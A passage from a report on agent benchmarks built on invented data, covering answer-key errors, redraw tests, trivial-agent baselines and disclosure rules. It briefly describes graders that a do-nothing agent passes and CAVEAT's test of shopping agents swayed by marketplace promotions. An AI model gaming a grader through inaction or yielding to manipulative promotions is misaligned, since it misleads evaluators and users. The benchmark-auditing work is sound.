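Each feasible request has a reference plan and each infeasible one a reference refusal, and all 800 of these reference answers score 1.0. Ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry each rated 50 of the plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and the team revised plans with low or disputed ratings. Qi and colleagues conclude that any gap between an agent's score and 1.0 is due to the agent rather than the scorer.

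If the maximum score is reachable on every task, then each task has at least one answer that passes all the checks at once. This rules out a problem like UGEN-V1's, where wrong labels keep even a perfect system from getting full marks. But it does not prove that the scorer accepts every good plan.

A good plan is most likely to fail on the checks for traveller types. TREK has 13 types, most with a list of facilities, and the hotel must offer at least one of them. The list for photographers is scenic rooms, sunrise calls and photography packages. A rooftop lounge, which is on the nightlife list, does not count, even though Qi and colleagues mention rooftop terraces when they explain what photographers want. Agents must work out each type's needs without seeing the lists. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources show these types of traveller exist but do not support the specific lists.

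The reference plans also do not show that the rules are sensible, because a benchmark's makers can loosen a rule until the plans pass. TREK's database gives a minimum length for each visit, but 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans would have failed it. Qi and colleagues therefore cap the required minimum at 60 minutes, so a plan that allows one hour for a theme park can score 1.0, although their guide recommends three to eight hours.

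The plans also don't prove that an agent could find them within the limit of 15 tool calls, because they come without a record of searches. By TREK's formula, a round trip through three cities takes 14 calls: four for flights, three each for hotels, attractions and cars, and one to submit the plan. An agent can search several cities for hotels in one call, so 15 calls are probably enough.

### Why the best agent failed more than half the tasks

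The best of 15 agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and passed every check on 46.2% of the feasible tasks. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, the median was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro passed none. GPT-5.6 also refused 97.0% of the infeasible requests for the right reason. Qi and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models from their location, and newer models would probably score higher.

The invented prices explain little of this. GPT-5.6 overspent on only 5.3% of tasks, but it failed the check for traveller types on 53.7% of the tasks where that check applied. About 85% of all requests name a traveller type, so GPT-5.6 probably failed this check on about 46% of the feasible tasks, out of the 53.8% that it failed in total. Without the check, its score could have been as high as 86%, the share of its plans that met the rules on opening hours and travel times.

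Many of these failures may be deserved, because search results show all of each hotel's facilities and a careful agent could choose a hotel that covers several plausible needs. But the score does not distinguish an agent that ignored the traveller from one that made a reasonable choice outside the list. Human ratings of the agents' plans could do so, though Qi and colleagues leave them to future work.

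Real city names cause another kind of failure. Nova-Pro planned a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki and scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, famous landmarks that are not in TREK's database. The instructions tell agents to use only what the tools return, so it was fair to count this as a failure, but invented city names would have prevented it.

### One set of facts for a whole company

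*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to business records. Its software creates a fictional company from an industry, a size, a business model, a list of the products the company uses and a random seed. A single store of facts, the entity graph, holds the company's employees, customers, deals, support tickets and calls. Simulators of 66 business products each show the part of this data that the real product would hold. For example, the simulator of Gong, which records sales calls, has the full transcript of a call, while the simulator of Salesforce, which manages customer records, lists the same call as an activity with the same participants and time.

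A separate generator builds databases for the company's own applications. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, describe the process, in which a language model takes part only in the design:

1. A person writes a list of business questions.
2. The model designs tables that could answer them and a plan for each column, including its type, distribution and share of missing values.
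3. Code fills the tables from these plans. If a customer or employee already exists in the entity graph, the code copies the details instead of drawing new ones.
4. The code adds rows that satisfy each question, along with near misses. For a question about failed jobs in Europe that nobody has deleted, one near miss is a deleted job that meets the other conditions.
5. The code adds a controlled number of dirty values.
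6. A program compares every shared key and value with the entity graph and rejects the database if any of them disagree.
7. The program runs each question on the finished tables and stores the result as the answer.

Because the answers come last, they include any rows that satisfy a question by chance. The near misses make it harder to get the right answer through careless work. To test this, Gruenbaum and colleagues run programs that deliberately drop a condition or ignore a link between tables, and flag any question that such a program answers correctly. They also check for ties. If a question asks for, say, the ten largest contracts, the tenth and eleventh must differ in value.

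### Dirty values and unanswerable questions

The dirty values include inconsistent capitals, extra spaces and placeholder text. The generator keeps them out of keys and any column it uses to compute an answer. This protects the answer key but removes much of the difficulty of messy data. An agent that counts "Germany" and "GERMANY" as two countries would make errors in a real database, but here it never encounters such values in a column used to compute an answer. The entity graph also has flaws in 3% of records, including duplicate customers and empty fields.

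Era by Eon also has questions that nobody can answer from the data. When the model proposes one for an internal database, it must name the missing table or column, and a validator rejects the question if the database design already contains that information. In the simulated products, one such question asks for a Net Promoter Score, a measure of customer loyalty that none of the systems stores. Invented data has an advantage here because its makers know everything the company's systems contain. In a real company, someone would have to search every system to be sure the figure was missing.

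For questions that do have answers, Gruenbaum and colleagues check that an agent can reach the facts. A program reads each audited fact through the tools that agents use and compares it with the stored answer. The check exposed a question that linked calls to customers through an internal identifier that no agent could see. Agents can match these records only by email address, so the makers now link them that way.

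### Tests of realism without real data

Since the companies are invented, Gruenbaum and colleagues have to test the data's realism without a real original to compare it with. For the internal databases, they shuffle each column separately, which keeps its values but destroys its relationships with other columns. They then train a classifier to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it fails, the columns are unrelated and, for example, large customers do not have larger deals. The test would catch columns that a script had drawn independently, but passing it shows only that some relationships exist, not that they are realistic.

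They score the entity graph on 28 checks, based largely on 13 reference targets such as the share of urgent tickets. A separate detector looks for signs that the data was generated, such as evenly spaced timestamps or customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. They scored 23 companies with the original generator and again with the improved one.

| Group of checks | Original | Improved | Improved companies with enough data |
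|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fields | 63.6 | 97.7 | 5 |
| Relationships between fields | 54.9 | 97.1 | 7 |
| Timing of events | 83.2 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Distribution across customers | 36.6 | 93.9 | 4 |
| Text | 34.3 | 98.6 | 23 |
| Overall | 60.3 | 99.1 | 23 |

The share of records that the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The generator and the scorecard use the same targets, so a high score mainly shows that the generator follows its instructions. Three of the 13 targets are unsourced estimates, and the makers acknowledge that a wrong target would produce wrong data without lowering the score. Most of the companies were too small for three of the five groups of checks, so the overall score mostly measures timing and text.

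The makers also used the detector's reports to decide what to fix, so a result of zero is not surprising. They have not calibrated the detector on a large set of real company records. It might flag many of those too, since real support desks also send the same sentence to hundreds of customers. They also score the generator on a seed they did not use in development. The lowest score there was 91, with no flagged records, so they did not simply tune the generator to particular seeds. However, this check cannot reveal whether the target itself is wrong, because the target is the same for every seed.

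### Nine models and one invented company

Gruenbaum and colleagues gave nine models 33 questions about one fictional company, three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini lowest with 42.4%. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable. Testing more of the 83 companies that were ready to use could have shown how much the scores depend on one random seed. The questions covered only the simulated products, so the results don't test the databases that the language model designed.

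No model correctly answered a question about the median time to resolve a support ticket. The data is consistent and each ticket is readable, but the agent has only 40 tool calls, each returning at most 8,000 characters. Overall, 106 of the 891 runs ended before the agent gave an answer. The makers' audit proves that each fact is readable, but not that an agent can read all the facts it needs within these limits.

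### CAVEAT and EComAgentBench: closer to real products

Other benchmark makers model their data more closely on the real world while still controlling the answers. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) test whether shopping agents buy the best product for the user when a marketplace promotes others. They recorded the ranges and combinations of prices and features in real listings, then generated products that fit them, without using real names. A laptop's weight and battery life should therefore trade off much as they do in a real shop, but an agent cannot rely on what it remembers about a brand.

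In each task, exactly one product meets every requirement and is the best on every preference. Programs check for ties, and a researcher completed every task through the website to confirm that a person could find and buy the right product. This makes the grading hard to dispute, but it also makes the choice clearer than in a real shop, where the lightest laptop rarely has the longest battery life and the shopper must decide which matters more.

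In CAVEAT's main result, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without promotions and 17.3% of runs with them. This result depends less on the invented products because, as in BOULDER, both sets of runs use the same ones. The drop could be smaller on real sites, since CAVEAT uses eight techniques at once and never promotes the best product.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses 3.7 million real Amazon products and 21.4 million reviews. A program chooses a target product and fixes the requirements before a language model writes any of the text, so the model cannot change the answer. Of 921 tasks, 662 passed validation. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.1%.

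Real data caused problems that TREK and CAVEAT avoid. Another product in such a large catalogue may fit the request as well as the target, so a model has to judge any recommendation other than the target. Few scores depended on this judgment, since 1,755 of the 1,838 correct results named the target itself. Du and colleagues checked all 17 other products that the judge had accepted for GPT-5.4 and found no errors.

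Amazon's records also contain mistakes, which the program copies into the requests, so requests built from real records can still be unrealistic. In one, a shopper wants a wireless charger that works with a phone "on the 2-COIN operating system". No real shopper would ask for that, but the grader requires it because it is in Amazon's record.

### Do scores on invented data carry over?

Qi and colleagues have not measured whether TREK's scores carry over to live booking sites. They think the most valuable next step is to compare TREK's rankings with independent human ratings on realistic scenarios. A more direct test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks with a real database and an invented one, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for travel or business data.

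The closest match is SynthWorlds, the pair of document collections that Gu and colleagues built to differ only in the names they contain. It isolates the effect of remembered names, but it cannot show what happens when invented prices lack the patterns of real ones.

Other studies compare generated questions with human or more realistic ones, and their results conflict. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Eight models were tested on both versions. The rank correlation between the two versions was perfect for average scores but only 0.30 for individual subjects. The perfect correlation was calculated from seven data points, although there were eight models. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), a test of finding suitable AI agents for a task, search methods ranked in a similar order on generated and realistic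 queries. Scores were lower on the realistic queries, partly because some of them had no suitable agent.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) gives the strongest evidence against relying on generated tests. It compares five language models in systems that look up documents before answering, with the search settings held constant. The models' ranking differed substantially between human and generated tests, and some correlations were negative, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Generated questions can also be so easy that they fail to distinguish between models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), this happened with a set written by GPT-4.1 mini, and its rank correlation with the human benchmark was 0.753.

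These studies changed the questions rather than the values in a database, so they are only indirect evidence about TREK. They suggest that large differences averaged over many tasks are the most likely to carry over to real data. GPT-5.6 would probably keep its 29-point lead over Kimi-K2.5, but the order of Gemma-4-31B at 12.0% and GLM-4.7 at 11.8% might change. Absolute scores are less likely to hold. Every feasible request in TREK has a known solution, and every infeasible one fails for a reason that can be proved from the database, whereas a real hotel may sell out while the agent is still planning. Control is therefore more useful for deciding whether an answer is correct, but the score of 46.2% does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 could plan a real trip.

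## What the cases share, and the checks and disclosures that address it

The table compares the main cases by whether their answers are arbitrary, wrong or guessable. A fault counts as documented if published rules, data or audits show that it occurs. It counts as possible if the design allows it but nobody has confirmed it.

| Benchmark | What made the values | Do they decide answers? | Documented fault | Possible fault | Main check |
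|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Code, mostly by GPT-4 | Yes | Arbitrary, wrong, guessable | – | Repeated trial runs, outside audit |
| TravelPlanner | Scripts, added to real records | Yes | Arbitrary | Guessable, by driving to save money | A human plan for every request |
| BOULDER | Scripts | In three of eight tasks | Arbitrary | Guessable, by listing every restaurant | Same values in both versions of a problem |
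| T1 | Scripts | Rarely | None | Guessable, when searches return nothing | Reference code by people |
| SemBench | Scripts, added to labelled media | In some queries | Arbitrary | Guessable, by naming every city | Answers computed from human labels |
| LocalSearchBench | A language model, added to real records | Probably often | None | Arbitrary, wrong | Model judge, human review of answers |
| UGEN | Language models | Yes | Wrong | Guessable, from shared words | Makers' check, outside audit |
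| Visual-TableQA | Language models | Yes | None | Wrong | Jury of five models, two annotators |
| OmniDocBench | Models' transcriptions | Yes | Wrong | Guessable, from a drafting model's coding style | Human correction |
| CLADDER | A script | Yes | Guessable | – | Classifier on surface features |
| TREK | Scripts | Yes | Arbitrary | Guessable, by booking five-star hotels | A reference answer for every request |
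| Era by Eon | Code that follows a model's design | Yes | None | Arbitrary | Comparison with one store of facts |

Wrong answers appear in benchmarks where a person or a model wrote the answer key. The models behind UGEN did not follow some of their instructions, OmniDocBench's annotators missed some errors in the drafts, and τ-bench's makers wrote some solutions that break the shop's or the airline's policy. In BOULDER, SemBench, TREK and Era by Eon, a program computes each answer from the finished data, and nobody has documented an answer that contradicts the data. The rule for computing an answer can still be disputable, as with BOULDER's train intervals.

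Random and model-written values need different checks. Whoever generates a random price knows its range and can easily draw another. When a model writes opening hours, nobody knows which of them are true until someone compares a sample with the real businesses. That comparison matters only if the benchmark is said to describe the world. TREK makes no such claim, but TravelPlanner and LocalSearchBench use the term "real-world".

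### Rules for records and for answers

A consistency check is a program that reports everything in the data that breaks a stated rule. For example, it can report an order for a product that does not exist. Like the rules behind BOULDER and T1, it does not catch plausible but false values or unrealistic frequencies.

Benchmark makers usually write such rules for records, but answer keys need them too. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrected τ-bench's answer keys. In three of the shop tasks, the key included exchanging an item for itself, which the shop's policy forbids. A program that compared the two item numbers would have caught all three errors.

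*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists the kinds of fault in τ-bench's airline tasks, including requests that are impossible because they concern a past date. The airline's policy gives the current time, so a program could also catch these with a simple rule that compares the date in each request with that time.

### Redrawing the values

In a redraw test, the benchmark's maker changes the random seed, regenerates every invented value and everything that depends on it, including budgets and answer keys, and reruns the same systems. The scores below are invented.

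| Seed | System A | System B | System C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 57 | 60 | 53 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 58 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 58 | 61 | 53 | −3 | 5 |
| 5 | 59 | 54 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 60 | 58 | 55 | 2 | 5 |

If the maker had published only seed 1, A would have seemed four points better than B. Over five seeds, A's lead averages two points, and B is ahead in two of them. The lead has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the standard error of its average is 4.7/√5, or 2.1 points. With five seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from −3.8 to 7.8 points, so these results do not establish which system is better.

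The result for C is much clearer. A's score varies by seven points, more than its average lead over C, but the two systems' scores rise and fall together, so the 95% interval for that lead is 4.1 to 5.9 points. The comparison therefore depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies, not on how much each score varies.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the variation may not come from the draw. Running each system several times on one seed shows how much its results vary when the draw is fixed.

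The test is easy to run for benchmarks like BOULDER and TREK, whose scripts can produce new data and new answers together. TravelPlanner would also need new human plans. If a language model wrote the values, the benchmark's maker would have to prompt it again and recheck the answers. The test would not expose a fault that is the same in every draw, such as CLADDER's cues.

### Hiding part of the question

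For a partial-input baseline, a tester removes something that the intended skill requires, such as the question, the table or the image, and gives the rest to a classifier or a language model. With a database benchmark, the tester can give an agent a request for a hotel but disconnect its search tools. If the agent still names the right hotel, it must have relied on memory, a cue in the request or luck.

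The baseline should be compared with the score from always giving the most common correct answer. If "no" is correct for 65% of the questions, always answering "no" scores 65%, so a baseline of 66% is no cause for concern. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, random guessing on 200 questions will exceed 57% only about once in 40 attempts, so a baseline of 60% deserves a closer look.

A high baseline can also come from legitimate knowledge, as it probably does in part for TruthfulQA. Even if one system finds no cue and its baseline is low, another system may still find one, as happened with TRACTA's event logs.

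### An agent that does nothing

Agents need a similar test, because leaving a database unchanged is sometimes the correct outcome. In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of criteria for task setup, grading and reporting, Zhu and colleagues recommend running trivial agents. They tried two on τ-bench. One did nothing and passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The other printed all the data and passed 40% and 9.6%.

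The agent that did nothing would have ranked first on the airline tasks in the original paper, where GPT-4o scored 35.2%, the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested. Doing nothing passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, and the grader does not require an explanation. The agent that printed everything passed a few more tasks because the grader checks whether a required piece of text appears anywhere in the agent's messages.

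These tasks have some use, since an agent that makes the forbidden change fails them, but they distort the overall score. An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks by doing nothing. An agent that scores 60% could have passed those 19 and only 11 of the 31 that require action (35%). Reporting separate scores for the two groups would show this. TREK's rule that an agent must refuse for the right reason would prevent most passes by inaction.

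Benchmark makers rarely run a trivial system on their own benchmarks. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included results for one (a search engine).

### Solutions that must get full marks

A reference solution is a complete worked answer that the maker runs through the benchmark's own tools and scorer. If it does not get full marks, the task is impossible, the solution is wrong or the scorer has a bug.

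How much a passing score proves depends on where the answer key comes from. TREK's scorer checks a plan against separate rules, so a perfect score is evidence that the plan follows them. τ-bench defines the correct final database as the one the reference actions produce, so replaying those actions succeeds even when they exchange an item for itself. Zhu and colleagues credited τ-bench with verified answers and a reference solution because the original paper describes both. Cuadron and colleagues published their corrections later the same year.

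Other makers have found the same limit. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests how agents cope with emotional customers. Its makers replayed the reference solutions automatically and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks (17%) that needed correction. They also had a person operate the tools on some tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that someone could complete them.

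In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding version. They choose a sequence of tool calls, and a language model writes a customer's request and database records to fit it. A program first replays the calls. A second agent then tries to complete the task by talking to the simulated customer. It gets the reference calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details missing. If it succeeds, the request probably contains enough information to reach the intended outcome. Success does not show that this outcome is the only reasonable one, so grading against the key may still count a good alternative as wrong.

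### Sound records with faulty tasks

τ-bench shows that a database can be sound while the tasks built on it are not. Although a script filled the database, people wrote the tasks. Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, read the conversation and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. To make the answer key, they could copy the agent's actions and edit them. This was easier than starting from nothing, but it has the same weakness as a drafted transcription.

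Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed all 165 tasks by hand and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They list new reference actions for 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks. None of the listed corrections changes a customer's record, a price or a flight. The original reference actions for one airline task included sending a $150 certificate to a customer who kept a delayed flight, although the policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation. One of the items exchanged for itself is in the same order as the $54.04 water bottle.

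The shop tasks had fewer corrections than the airline tasks, at 16% against 48%. Yao and colleagues had run each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and inspected those it rarely or never passed, which may have helped. The airline's rules are also more complicated.

The 42 corrections overstate the number of wrong grades. At least seven of the shop corrections only allow independent steps to be done in a different order, remove a calculation or replace one lookup tool with another. τ-bench compares final databases, so these changes should not affect any result. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 92% for the shop and 70% for the airline, which means that about nine shop tasks and 15 airline tasks were impossible for any agent to pass.

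They also found that 53 shop instructions and 31 airline instructions lacked necessary details. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, though the answer key accepts only one. Here the invented data did contribute, because the instruction would have been clear if the script had given that customer a single card.

The table shows the scores of three models before and after the corrections, averaged over three runs.

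| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. It gained 33.6 points, but a 70% limit could have lowered its score by at most 30, so the new answer keys cannot be the only cause. The clearer instructions probably account for part of the gain, and chance may account for some too, since each run has only 50 airline tasks.

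Yao and colleagues had examined failures themselves but didn't notice the scale of the problem. In a sample of 50 failed airline conversations, they blamed the agent for 98% and the simulated customer for 2%. The agent had failed 63.3% of its runs, so if 30% of the tasks were impossible, they would have caused 30/63.3, or 47%, of the failures. The published categories were the agent, the simulated customer and "other", with none for a wrong answer key. Reviewers who assume the key is correct will tend to blame the agent for any difference from it.

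An agent that does nothing would probably still pass about 38% of the corrected airline tasks, because the listed corrections offset each other. Four tasks that had required no change now require one, and four that had required a change no longer do.

The Princeton leaderboard drops the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. *τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 as faulty, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores agents on the other 26. Both pages cite *SABER*, so their count does not independently confirm Cuadron and colleagues' 24. Each of the 26 tasks is worth almost four points, so the clean version can't separate agents of similar ability.

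Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, included fixes to the old tasks when it released τ³-Bench in March 2026. It credited outside audits, especially Amazon's, and user contributions, including several from Anthropic. As with OmniDocBench, scores are comparable only within one version.

### Auditing a random sample

A full review like Amazon's is practical for 165 tasks but expensive for thousands. Auditors can instead estimate the error rate from a random sample. Suppose they draw 100 questions at random from a benchmark of 2,000, work out each answer before looking at the key, and find 10 errors in the key.

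The best estimate is an error rate of 10%, or 200 wrong answers, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, or roughly 100 to 350 wrong answers. If the auditors checked 400 answers and found 40 errors, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 13%. If they checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Auditors who check only suspicious answers find errors faster, but they cannot estimate the overall error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a test about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit. Its makers acknowledge that they have not measured the error rate of the whole set and that a uniform random audit would establish it. They also left unchanged about 95 answers that a capable system disagreed with, because they could not prove those answers wrong.

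An error rate does not reveal what the errors do to a ranking. Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate this for BIRD, a test in which systems translate questions into database queries. In a sample of about 500 questions, 11.65% of the stored queries were wrong. They then adjusted each system's score *p* for the error rate *e* with the formula

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

This lowered the leading system's result from 74.9% to about 69%, with an interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. The system could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.

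The formula assumes that a wrong key reverses every verdict, so any answer that disagrees with a wrong key must be right. That is unrealistic, because an answer can differ from a wrong key and still be wrong. T5-Base, a small, old model, scored 6.3% on BIRD, and the adjustment gives it an interval from 14.6% to 18.4%. This would require T5-Base to solve most of the questions with wrong keys while failing almost all of those with correct keys, which is hard to believe.

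Correcting the answers and regrading the systems avoids this assumption. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sampled 100 BIRD questions, corrected them by hand and ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on both versions. This measures how the corrections change each system's score and rank, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish systems with similar scores.

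### Questions from several models

To limit a model's advantage on questions it wrote, a benchmark's maker can divide the writing among several models, record which model wrote each question, and compare each model's score on its own questions with its score on the rest.

The comparison has to allow for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 72% on the questions it wrote and 60% on the others, while its rivals score 65% and 63% on the same two groups. The model's questions seem to be about two points easier for its rivals, which leaves about ten points of its own 12-point gap unexplained. The benchmark's maker should then audit the answers to that model's questions, because wrong answers were the largest cause of such gaps in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

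Visual-TableQA would suit this test. It reports a separate validity rate for each model that wrote questions, so its makers presumably know which model wrote each one. They could check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on its own questions than on the rest.

As with Visual-TableQA's jury, using several models does not remove an error that they all make.

### What makers have to disclose

Users can choose the right check only if they know which values are invented. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, has no item on this. They ask makers to verify their answers, describe known flaws and estimate the effects of those flaws, but a maker could do all of this without mentioning that the prices are random. The checklist's item on statistical significance comes partly from BetterBench, a 2024 framework by Anka Reuel and colleagues that rates benchmarks on 46 practices.

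Datasheets for datasets, a form of documentation that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, come closer. Makers state whether they observed the data directly, got it from people's reports or derived it from other data, and whether they validated it. A random fare does not fit any of these descriptions well, though a conscientious maker would explain it in the datasheet.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files and fields. Its vocabulary for responsible AI includes a free-text entry on how the makers filled in missing values. This entry suits values like TravelPlanner's cuisines or Meituan's opening hours, but because it covers the whole dataset, it can easily leave out a field.

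Some conferences now require this kind of description. For 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include a Croissant metadata file with a minimal set of responsible-AI information. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warn that submissions without this information will be flagged in review. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* prompts authors to name the tasks their dataset was not designed for and the conditions in which they expect it to fail.

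These rules have a gap that matters for invented data. The track accepts data generators and simulated environments, according to NeurIPS's introduction to it, but the hosting guidelines exempt executable environments and code from having to host a dataset. A simulated shop whose records come with its code could probably qualify for this exemption, and its makers might then never fill in a Croissant file. The call for papers also invites audits and new ways of documenting data, so NeurIPS would be a natural place to propose a remedy.

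The papers differ in how easily a reader can learn about invented values. The title of the UGEN-V1 paper, *Generative Benchmark Creation for Table Union Search*, indicates that the benchmark is generated. Yao and colleagues describe the generated records in their main text but not in their abstract. Xie and colleagues explain TravelPlanner's random fares and cities field by field in an appendix. Readers of TripCraft, which presumably reuses those fares, would have to trace its flight table back to that appendix.

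Some details appear only in prompts or code, such as LocalSearchBench's instruction to fill every field and CLADDER's rule for collider-bias answers. Descriptions can also disagree with the code, as with TravelPlanner's two rates for driving. A disclosure is therefore most reliable when the script that generates the data also generates the disclosure.

### A label for every field

A provenance label marks whether a field's values were observed, computed, drawn at random or written by a model. The table shows possible labels for some fields in TravelPlanner and one in LocalSearchBench.

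| Field | Label | Source or rule | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times | Observed | US flight records, March 2022 | Little |
| Flight price | Drawn at random | Distance times a factor from 0.2 to 0.5 | Budget |
| Driving cost | Computed | Distance times a fixed rate | Budget |
| Restaurant name | Observed | Zomato dataset | Must match the database |
| Restaurant city | Drawn at random | One of the database's cities | Location of each meal |
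| Restaurant cuisine | Drawn at random | List of cuisines | Cuisine requests |
| Lodging price | Observed | Airbnb dataset | Budget |
| Opening hours (LocalSearchBench) | Written by a model | Prompt for a reasonable weekly schedule | Questions about times |

A complete label would also include the random seed or the model's version, and the result of any check. The makers can easily record this information when they build the data, but it can be impossible to reconstruct later, as with GPT-4's fake clinical trial.

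One label for a whole field is sometimes too coarse. LocalSearchBench's ratings mix original and model-written values, so each record needs its own label. Labeling fields separately can also hide a false combination. The name of TravelPlanner's room in Bushwick conflicts with its listed city, but a reader can notice this only by seeing the two together. The label for the city should therefore state that the makers assigned it without regard to the name.

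Labels for invented values belong in the documentation, not in the records that an agent reads. If every randomly assigned cuisine were marked, the agent could use the marks to tell when its memory was unreliable, and the benchmark would test something different.

With labels, a program could also trace which fields each answer depends on and mark every question that uses an invented value. For BOULDER, for example, a redraw test could then cover only the three tasks that depend on added values.
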